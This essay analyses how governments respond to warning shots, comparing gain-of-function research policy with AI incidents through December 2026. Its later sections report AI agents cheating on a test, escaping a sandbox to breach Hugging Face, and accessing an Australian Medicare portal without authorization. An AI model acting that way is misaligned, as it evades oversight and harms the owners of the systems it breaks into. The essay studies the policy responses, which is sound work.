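Partisanship probably delayed stricter rules at first, though this is hard to prove, and the Biden administration did eventually tighten them. From 2021 to 2024, a Democrat who called for stricter rules could appear to be endorsing Republican accusations against Fauci, and virologists could dismiss a proposed restriction as an attack on science. Partisanship more clearly helped bring about the ban. By early 2025, The New Atlantis described Trump and his health advisers as poised to ban the research, while virologists who had argued for the research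 for years were sidelined. Senator Rand Paul led the committee that questioned Fauci about the pandemic's origin (Boggs, 2026, *Fauci invokes the Fifth Amendment at Senate hearing on COVID-19 pandemic origins*). Paul also wrote the Risky Research Review Act.

A ban that one party adopted partly because of a disputed accusation could be vulnerable when the other party returns to power. The EPA cited a contested finding that the explosion in West, Texas, was arson when it reconsidered its chemical safety rules. A Democratic administration that considered the laboratory theory discredited could reconsider the gain-of-function ban on similar grounds, although the research would be just as risky if COVID-19 came from a market.

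### Whether the restriction was cheap

Soares joked that the only economic force behind gain-of-function research was "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool and might be helpful." He was roughly right that little money was at stake, since the 2014 pause initially stopped about 20 projects and no large industry depends on making viruses more dangerous.

But a ban that gives up little can still be hard to adopt. Most gain-of-function experiments are harmless, and officials relied on specialists to identify the dangerous ones. Some of those specialists did the research or worked with people who did, so they had a lot at stake, while most people who would die in a pandemic had never heard of the research. This is Olson's problem of small groups with large stakes, made worse because the government was asking members of the small group for advice.

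Some people also opposed a ban on its merits. One commenter on Soares's post thought a ban would be a mistake and took it as a good sign that governments had not panicked and imposed one. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the benefits of the research as negligible, but GAO's experts were evenly divided on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. Officials who thought it had may have decided badly, but the right decision was not obvious. This makes the case weaker evidence about AI, because a government that rejected a ban for scientific reasons might still accept one on a technology it considered more dangerous.

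### Whether governments did almost nothing

When Soares wrote his post, "almost nothing" was a fair description of new rules on the research itself. NIH had ended and then restored one grant, and the biosecurity board was still working on its advice. A commenter asked him whether he would become more optimistic about AI if governments restricted gain-of-function research within a year. By October 2023, Congress had barred HHS from funding some research in countries of concern, and Florida had banned some research, though it probably was not happening there. Neither measure would have given Soares much reason to become more optimistic about AI.

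The funding ban of July 2026 is a much stronger challenge, because the US government now refuses to pay for the kind of experiment Soares wanted stopped. The ban took six and a half years, but his post did not set a deadline, and its premise could have been true in 2022 and become false since.

The 2024 election determined when the ban came and how strict it was, but without the pandemic there probably would have been no ban. The election mattered because a Democratic administration would probably have kept the 2024 policy, which relied on stricter review. But Trump's first administration lifted the earlier pause on funding in December 2017, and his second suspended funding in May 2025. The president and his party were the same, and the most important difference was the pandemic. It turned an obscure question about research grants into a Republican cause and made Bhattacharya, who opposed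 lockdowns, prominent enough to run NIH.

A better defense of Soares is that he asked for much more than this. He wanted a global ban, or some better form of international coordination biosecurity experts might recommend. A note on If Anyone Builds It acknowledged in 2025 that the United States seemed inclined to stop paying for the research, but said there had been little or no global coordination, which is still true. The American ban does not cover privately funded research even in the United States, and a virus that escaped from a laboratory abroad could reach Americans within days.

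Soares's third premise therefore needs rewriting. Governments did little for more than four years, and then one of them imposed a strict ban on its own spending, which is far more than nothing but well short of a global ban.

### Biology and AI as targets for regulation

The gain-of-function ban is less encouraging for AI regulation than it first appears, because the government stopped the research mainly by refusing to fund it. It can't stop AI companies that way if they raise their own money.

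| | Gain-of-function research | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mostly governments | Mostly private companies and investors |
| Easiest way to stop it | Withhold grants | Pass a law or use existing powers over companies |
| Who would lose | A small number of laboratories | Large companies, their investors and many users |
| Rivalry between countries | Little reason to race | Strong fear of falling behind, especially between the United States and China |
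| Physical bottleneck | None as narrow, though DNA suppliers can help | Advanced chips, which depend on suppliers in a few countries |
| Public understanding of the danger | Everyone knows what a plague is | The most serious risks are unfamiliar and disputed |

Stopping private research would take a new statute, and nearly all advanced AI development is private. Congress has not even passed Paul's bill, and a bill that seriously restricted AI companies would face much richer opponents.

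Governments have some advantages with AI. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a few governments acting together could influence AI development everywhere, at least for a while. The day after Soares published his post, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. This was more disruptive than anything it had done about gain-of-function research, and some commentators took it as evidence that governments would treat AI far more seriously than biology. An AI system that could help overthrow a government might also frighten officials more than a virus does, since the pandemic gave many governments more power, at least temporarily.

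But taking a technology seriously can mean developing it faster. Jacob Cannell, another commenter on Soares's post, gave the example of nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard realized they were possible and, with Albert Einstein's help, warned the American government, which listened and built the bomb. The chip restrictions were similarly meant to keep the United States ahead of China, and they didn't limit what American companies could build.

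### Whether an AI disaster would have a clearer cause

After an AI disaster, people would at least want to know which system did the damage and why.

The AI system behind a disaster would often be easier to identify than the origin of COVID-19 has been. Companies usually keep records of what their models do, and a US court can order an American company to hand those records over. No court could do that to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. This advantage would disappear if someone had copied the model, run it in an uncooperative country or deleted the records.

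It would be harder to agree on why the system did it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, predicted in the comments that people would find an explanation that didn't blame AI in general, such as one company having an evil chief executive. A single disaster could also involve a criminal who misused a model, a company that skipped its tests, and a model that ignored its instructions. Each explanation would suggest a different law, and everyone involved would have a reason to blame somebody else.

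Bensinger thought the problem would be worse for AI than for biology. To learn the right lesson from COVID-19, which might have started with a lab leak, officials only had to imagine a virus that did leak, whereas after an early AI accident they would have to imagine a far more capable system that fails in different ways. This is a good argument about superintelligence, but the accident could still justify rules on testing or security, as could the terrorist attack that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine.

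The political parties might also choose different explanations for an AI disaster. They had not taken firm sides on gain-of-function research before 2020, but they divided over it afterward. If the disaster happened during an election campaign, or if the company responsible were close to one party, Americans might soon disagree about its cause along party lines. An independent investigator with access to companies' records could reduce this risk, but only if it existed before the disaster and both parties trusted it.

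### How much one case can show

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, said the only viable reply to Soares he had heard was that governments, unlike the weightlifter, are large and inconsistent, so they can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. He still put the chance of a sane government response to AI at only about 10 percent.

One failure to respond well to a serious warning should make people more pessimistic about the next response, but not certain that it will fail too. As an invented example, suppose that governments respond well to either 60 percent or 10 percent of serious warnings, and that both rates seem equally likely at first. The chance of a good response to the next warning is then 35 percent. It drops to about 25 percent after one failure, and to about 11 percent only after five in a row.

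If the funding ban counts as half a success, the gain-of-function case should lower the estimate even less. Most of Soares's pessimism would then have to come from his fourth premise, about the money and rivalry behind AI. That premise is plausible, but the pandemic is not evidence for it.

Critics also looked for harder problems that governments had handled well. A commenter, Mau, suggested nuclear proliferation. Many countries would have liked nuclear weapons, and far more could have built them than did. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, agreed that preventing proliferation was probably harder than banning gain-of-function research. But he pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and could put heavy pressure on their allies. They also kept their own weapons. A similar agreement on AI might stop smaller countries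 while the United States and China continued developing it.

Other successes are less useful for comparison. Governments restricted CFCs when replacements were on the way, and chemical weapons after armies had found them disappointing. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, recalled the philosopher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that things are easy to ban if nobody really wants them. AI clearly doesn't meet that condition. Gain-of-function research nearly does, but the United States still took years to act on it, so the rule doesn't predict how quickly governments will act.

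Bensinger makes a stronger version of Soares's argument. He accepts that governments have sometimes responded well to threats, but thinks superintelligent AI would require them to do better than any government ever has. He sees the pandemic as a rare chance to test whether outside advocates could bring about such an improvement, and they did not. On this view, the nuclear example is reassuring only to someone who thinks AI is about as hard to control as nuclear weapons. The argument therefore depends less on how governments behave than on how dangerous and hard to control AI will be, which the history of disasters can't settle.

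### The ban as a precedent for AI

By August 2026, Joe Borelli, a former Republican leader of the New York City Council, had used the funding ban to argue for action on AI. In *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (Washington Examiner, 2026), he wrote that the ban showed Trump was willing to step in when experts took reckless risks. He thinks AI developers are repeating the mistakes of gain-of-function researchers, and he wants companies to report harmful incidents, federal rules to cover AI systems that companies use only internally, and the United States to negotiate with China over the pace of development.

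Borelli is right that the ban disproves the most pessimistic view, that the American government can never restrict a dangerous technology after a disaster. It also shows that a Republican administration can do so despite the party's dislike of regulation. But Borelli opposes the "same extreme approach" for AI because he wants American companies to keep building it. Soares could reply that this is the difference he had in mind, since even someone who admires the gain-of-function ban does not want one like it for AI.

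Borelli's proposals fit better with an objection Soares considered in 2022, that the government action needed on AI might be fairly modest. Soares said he did not really understand this view. Chan offered a version of it in the comments, arguing that governments find it easier to do things they already know how to do, such as imposing sanctions or breaking up large companies. Another commenter replied that breaking up AI companies would make them race each other harder. Governments may therefore find it easy to adopt a familiar measure after a disaster even if it is the wrong one.

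### What remains of Soares's argument

The gain-of-function case suggests that a disaster with a disputed cause may lead one country to adopt strict rules years later, if a party that blames the technology wins power. Those rules may not reach private companies or the rest of the world. The case does not show that an AI disaster would fail to bring serious regulation. COVID-19 was an unclear warning about laboratories because its origin is disputed, and the United States still eventually banned funding for the most dangerous research.

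Soares also made a weaker claim, which holds up better. He wrote that anyone who expects governments to behave more sensibly after a warning shot needs to explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021. The 2026 ban offers one possible answer, since policy changed when critics of the research establishment took over the agencies. But they gained that influence through an election, which nobody can count on winning at the right time.

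The delay is an even better reason not to rely on a warning shot. The funding ban came more than six years after the first reports of COVID-19. The ban was still useful because the experiments that worried people in 2020 were much the same in 2026. AI changed enormously over the same period, which began almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If rules for AI took equally long, they might apply to systems that hardly anyone still used.

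Eli Lifland, a forecaster, was more hopeful than Soares and tried to estimate how much warning shots might help. He put the chance of at least one warning shot at 75 percent, the chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan for it at 50 percent, and the chance that they could get the plan carried out at 35 percent. He gave the plan a 5 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. Multiplying these gives about 0.7 percent, which he considered fairly high for anything that might reduce the risk from AI. The estimates were quick guesses, but two of the four depend on what people do before the disaster.

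Soares's argument is also almost entirely about governments. AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah replied that they had mainly expected warning shots to influence AI companies and researchers. Companies can change their plans without a vote in Congress, and some of their staff already worry about the risks. Thomas Larsen, another AI safety researcher, estimated an 80 percent chance that a warning shot would lead to more work on safety and more caution about building stronger systems, mostly because developers would take the danger more seriously. Habryka doubted this and offered to bet against it.

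## What AI incidents have changed so far

Larsen and Habryka disagreed about warning shots that had not happened yet. By December 2026 there had been several AI incidents, and governments had passed new laws in response to some of them. None of the incidents came close to a catastrophe, so they are evidence only about how governments react to fairly small warnings.

### ChatGPT, an event without a disaster

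OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within two months it had 100 million users. The release counts as a potential focusing event only because Birkland's definition includes events that reveal possible future harm, since it was not an accident and did no sudden harm. The Option Space argues that the release opened a policy window that led to a series of open letters from researchers, changes to the EU's AI Act and the creation of government AI safety institutes.

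The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal regulated AI systems by their use, for example in hiring or policing, and had almost nothing on general-purpose models, which people can use for nearly anything. National governments had started drafting provisions on these models before ChatGPT came out, but its popularity made the models one of the main issues in the negotiations. Late in 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried and failed to replace the binding rules for these models with self-regulation. The final act requires developers to document their general-purpose models, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess severe risks and report serious incidents. The EU adopted it in May 2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Congress took roughly as long to legislate after the Exxon Valdez oil spill.

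Other responses came faster but had less legal force. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the EU signed a non-binding declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States set up institutes that test models but cannot stop a company from releasing one. Both still exist, under new names without the word "safety." President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later.

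Wentworth had doubted that alarming demonstrations would get governments to regulate AI. ChatGPT's effect on regulation is some evidence against his view, although the effect was largest where legislators were already considering a bill.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to their son's suicide that April.

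Attribution was only partly clear. The families had records of the conversations, which left little doubt about what the chatbots had written. But a suicide usually has several causes, and OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused this one.

A California state senator introduced a bill on companion chatbots in January 2025, three months after the first lawsuit, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. The deaths thus led to a binding law within 20 months of the first one. On the day he signed it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of such chatbots, which he thought might amount to a total ban for minors.

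### Grok's sexualized images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In late December 2025 xAI enabled it to edit pictures, and users began asking it to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, based on a campaign group's research.

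The images appeared on X, where anyone could see them, so nobody had to investigate which system was responsible. But according to the Sunday Times' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026), lawyers and regulators were unsure whether to hold the user who asks for an image or the platform that makes it legally responsible. In July, Jess Asato, a British member of Parliament, asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the case as a test of an AI company's liability for its outputs.

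Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok. Musk at first laughed off the trend but relented in mid-January, when xAI said it would block such edits of real people wherever they were illegal.

Britain changed its law fastest. A 2025 act had already made it a crime to create or request such images, but the government had not brought that part into force. It did so on February 6, about six weeks after the scandal began, as The Independent's *What to know about UK legal changes* reported. The scandal changed the offense's start date but not its scope. The government also used a crime bill already before Parliament to ban companies from supplying "nudification" tools, which undress people in photographs.

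The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to remove illegal images they know about, and requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of new features before launching them. But *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) points out that the law applies only once somebody shares an image on a platform, so it doesn't cover tools that people use in private. Legislators closed part of that gap by adding a ban on nudification tools to a package of amendments to the AI Act. Parliament gave the package final approval in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the ban took effect in early December.

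Vergnolle wonders whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had. The Commission began investigating X under the Digital Services Act soon after the images appeared, and she considers the investigation a test of whether regulators can enforce that law at all. If they can't enforce it against images of child abuse, which are illegal everywhere in the EU, they will find it harder to enforce against content whose harm people dispute.

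### The Hugging Face breach

An AI agent is a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. They obtained some internal data and credentials, but nobody was in physical danger.

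Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 and suspected an AI agent, but did not name its owner. OpenAI confirmed five days later that its models were responsible (Financial Express' *AI kill switch coming soon?*). Attribution was quick and clear only because OpenAI came forward.

Members of Congress proposed several bills. One new bill would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a developer loses control of a model. A bill on reporting AI incidents was already a month old. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's statement to regulate the developers of the largest models. They had published an earlier draft law on AI in June, before the breach (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In September Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill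 to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a regulator had written safety rules.

Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that even OpenAI's head of global affairs wanted Congress to set mandatory national requirements, including independent assessments and incident reporting. Railroads and tanker owners did not offer legislators similar support.

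On September 30 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents. Its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause, while other senators asked for more public reporting. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next (Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify. The day before the hearing, an advocacy group sued OpenAI in California, alleging that it broke the state's computer-access law, and asked for an injunction instead of money. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

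The main result from the White House was a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards, which President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed on September 29. Trump called it "morally binding," according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) notes that nobody can enforce it in court, although the text leaves open the possibility of making it law. AI Central's blog post *Incumbent Advantage* criticizes the accord for naming no auditors and setting no deadlines, and argues that the companies had publicly asked for more than they signed. It also suggests that they may want to write the future rules themselves, because smaller competitors would find the same controls much more expensive. The post adds that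 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over agent incidents, which could matter more than the accord because the FTC can compel companies to hand over documents.

Yudkowsky and Soares complained in 2025 that people had reacted to earlier signs of this behavior with indifference. Policymakers in Washington are no longer indifferent, but four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had not passed any of these bills.

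### The Medicare breach in Australia

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and took unpublished figures. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company discovered the breach in August but did not tell the Australian government until September 10, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). OpenAI admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed government websites without authorization, and apologized for its handling of the matter.

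The breach did little damage, and officials and the public learned of it long after the company did, so it fits Birkland's definition poorly. It still drew a larger promise of regulation than any other agent incident. On November 10 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review and announced a plan for an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. Companies with the most advanced models would have to keep them secure, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, publish their safety frameworks and report incidents quickly (Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026)). The review also suggested a new crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from causing harm.

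The government promised to legislate on AI eight weeks before OpenAI told it about the breach, so the breach did not prompt that promise. In December 2025 the government had abandoned its earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI, a decision that experts criticized in IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. But on July 15, 2026, Albanese promised to legislate national AI standards in early 2027. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot* shows that he was then mostly concerned with electricity, water, copyright and foreign monopolies.

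The breach seems to have changed the scope of the plan more than its timing. A consultation paper open for comment until October 9 suggested incident reporting for companies that train large models in Australia, according to Mondaq's *Australia's AI Infrastructure Consultation* (2026). The November plan applies to every company that has frontier models and wants to operate there, wherever it trains them. The bill is still due in 2027.

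The companies have shown little sign of opposition. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). The US government may be less receptive, since it has already objected to Australia's social media rules. But a parliamentary committee has since gone further than the Australian government. Its 46 recommendations include giving evaluators "employee-like access" to AI companies (Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026).

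A reporting rule would have solved only part of the problem. Australia already requires companies to disclose intrusions into their own systems within 72 hours, as TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) explains. Under a similar limit for AI companies, the Australian government would have learned of the incident by early September at the latest. But OpenAI could not have reported it for at least six weeks before that, because it did not know what its own agent had done.

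No one has faced charges. The Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

### Incidents that changed little

Most agent incidents got no separate response. Fortune reported that by October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The breaches of Hugging Face and Medicare became political issues partly because each had an identifiable victim that could complain. Other incidents added to the general alarm in September, but any one of them is hard to connect to a particular bill.

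The emergency over PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, is harder to classify. In October 2026 security researchers used AI to find serious flaws in it, and its developers released urgent fixes. Information Age reports that several Australian government websites went offline while officials repaired them. AI had made the flaws easier to find, but the researchers wanted them fixed. No government appears to have adopted a new law in response. In November Australia's cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, said the government should use AI to find vulnerabilities "before others do," though he didn't mention the PHP emergency. That is sensible advice, but it also fits Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that people would answer an AI scare by calling for more AI.

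### Moves to delay or override AI rules

While some legislators were responding to incidents, others were trying to loosen AI rules or stop new ones. In the EU, the Grok scandal led legislators to add a ban on nudification tools to a deregulation bill, but the resulting law still postponed some of the AI Act's obligations. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the postponement as a way to simplify compliance and avoid legal uncertainty.

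In the United States the dispute is mainly about pre-emption, meaning federal action that overrides state law. The industry's attempts to get pre-emption through Congress have mostly failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withholding some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these executive measures is a statute, and privacy advocates argue that the measures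 cannot cancel state laws.

Political pressure worked against state AI laws where the legal authority to block them was doubtful. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a bill on the most powerful AI models was "unfixable." The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary with almost 70 percent of the vote (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). He plans to bring the bill back. Colorado, facing lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026.

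After the agent incidents, the debate in Congress shifted in the states' favor. The June draft would have frozen state AI laws for three years, and the FRONTIER Act would block new state obligations on developers in three areas, including incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep stricter rules. Congress settled its long dispute over oil spills the same way, by setting a national minimum that states could exceed. But the election probably influenced Trahan's proposal more than the breaches did. Democrats had just won both chambers, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month.

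Companies have a reasonable case for one national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses. Fiefia replies that even a three-year freeze on state laws is "a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### Whether child safety moves faster than loss of control

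The table gives the main response to each event by early December 2026.

| Event | Harm | Attribution | Main response | Legal form | Time from event | Earlier draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | None at release | Clear | EU rules for general-purpose models | EU regulation | 18 months | Yes, a 2021 bill |
| Chatbot deaths, from 2024 | Suicides of teenagers | Disputed | California's companion chatbot rules | State statute | 20 months | No |
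| Grok images: Britain | Sexualized images of women and children | Clear | Crime of creating or requesting them | Statute | 6 weeks | Yes, already passed |
| Grok images: EU | Same | Clear | Ban on nudification tools | EU regulation | Under 6 months to final vote | A bill to attach it to |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Access to data and credentials | Clear after 5 days | White House accord | Voluntary | 11 weeks | Several bills, none passed |
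| Medicare breach, 2026 | Unpublished statistics taken | Clear once OpenAI disclosed it | Plan for a regulator and mandatory standards | None yet; bill due in 2027 | Nearly 5 months | Partly |
| PHP flaws, 2026 | Websites offline for repairs | AI helped find the flaws | Software fixes | None | Days | No |

Incidents that hurt children have led to binding law, while escapes by AI agents have so far led to pledges and plans. Congress followed the same pattern in 2025 when it passed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a request. The FRONTIER Act would leave state rules protecting minors in place.

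But the comparison favors child safety incidents, because the agent breaches are more recent. The EU had not yet passed its nudification ban when the incidents behind it were as old as the Hugging Face breach is now. The child safety incidents were also more severe, since teenagers died, while nobody was physically hurt in the agent breaches. An agent that shut down a hospital might prompt a much faster response.

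Concern for children's safety does not guarantee a law, either. A bipartisan bill on protecting children online has repeatedly stalled in Congress, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. In September 2025, two weeks before he signed the companion chatbot bill, Newsom signed another law that no AI disaster had prompted. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so that category would not cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

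How much a law hurts companies and how far it had already been prepared explain the differences at least as well as its subject does. A ban on nudification tools takes away a product that hardly any large company wants to defend, and free credit freezes after the Equifax breach similarly did little harm to credit bureaus. Britain's law was quickest because Parliament had already passed it. Kingdon's followers would expect this, but they would also have to explain why Congress has passed nothing on rogue agents, even though it had several drafts and the largest companies were asking for rules. The best explanation is that the White House preferred voluntary commitments and Congress had not settled how far to override the states.

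### Rules too new to judge

None of these rules is old enough for the five-year check. The AI Act reaches it in 2029, California's chatbot law in 2030, and the EU's nudification ban in 2031. There has also been little time for enforcement, and most of the governments that adopted the rules are still in office.

The early losses fit the idea that a reform is safest once companies have spent money on it. The EU postponed obligations that companies did not yet have to meet, and Colorado replaced its law about six weeks before it was due to take effect. California's chatbot law applied less than three months after Newsom signed it, and Britain's offense applied almost at once, though neither requires much investment. Australia's plan is the most vulnerable, because Parliament will not see a bill until 2027 and companies may not have to comply before the election due in 2028.
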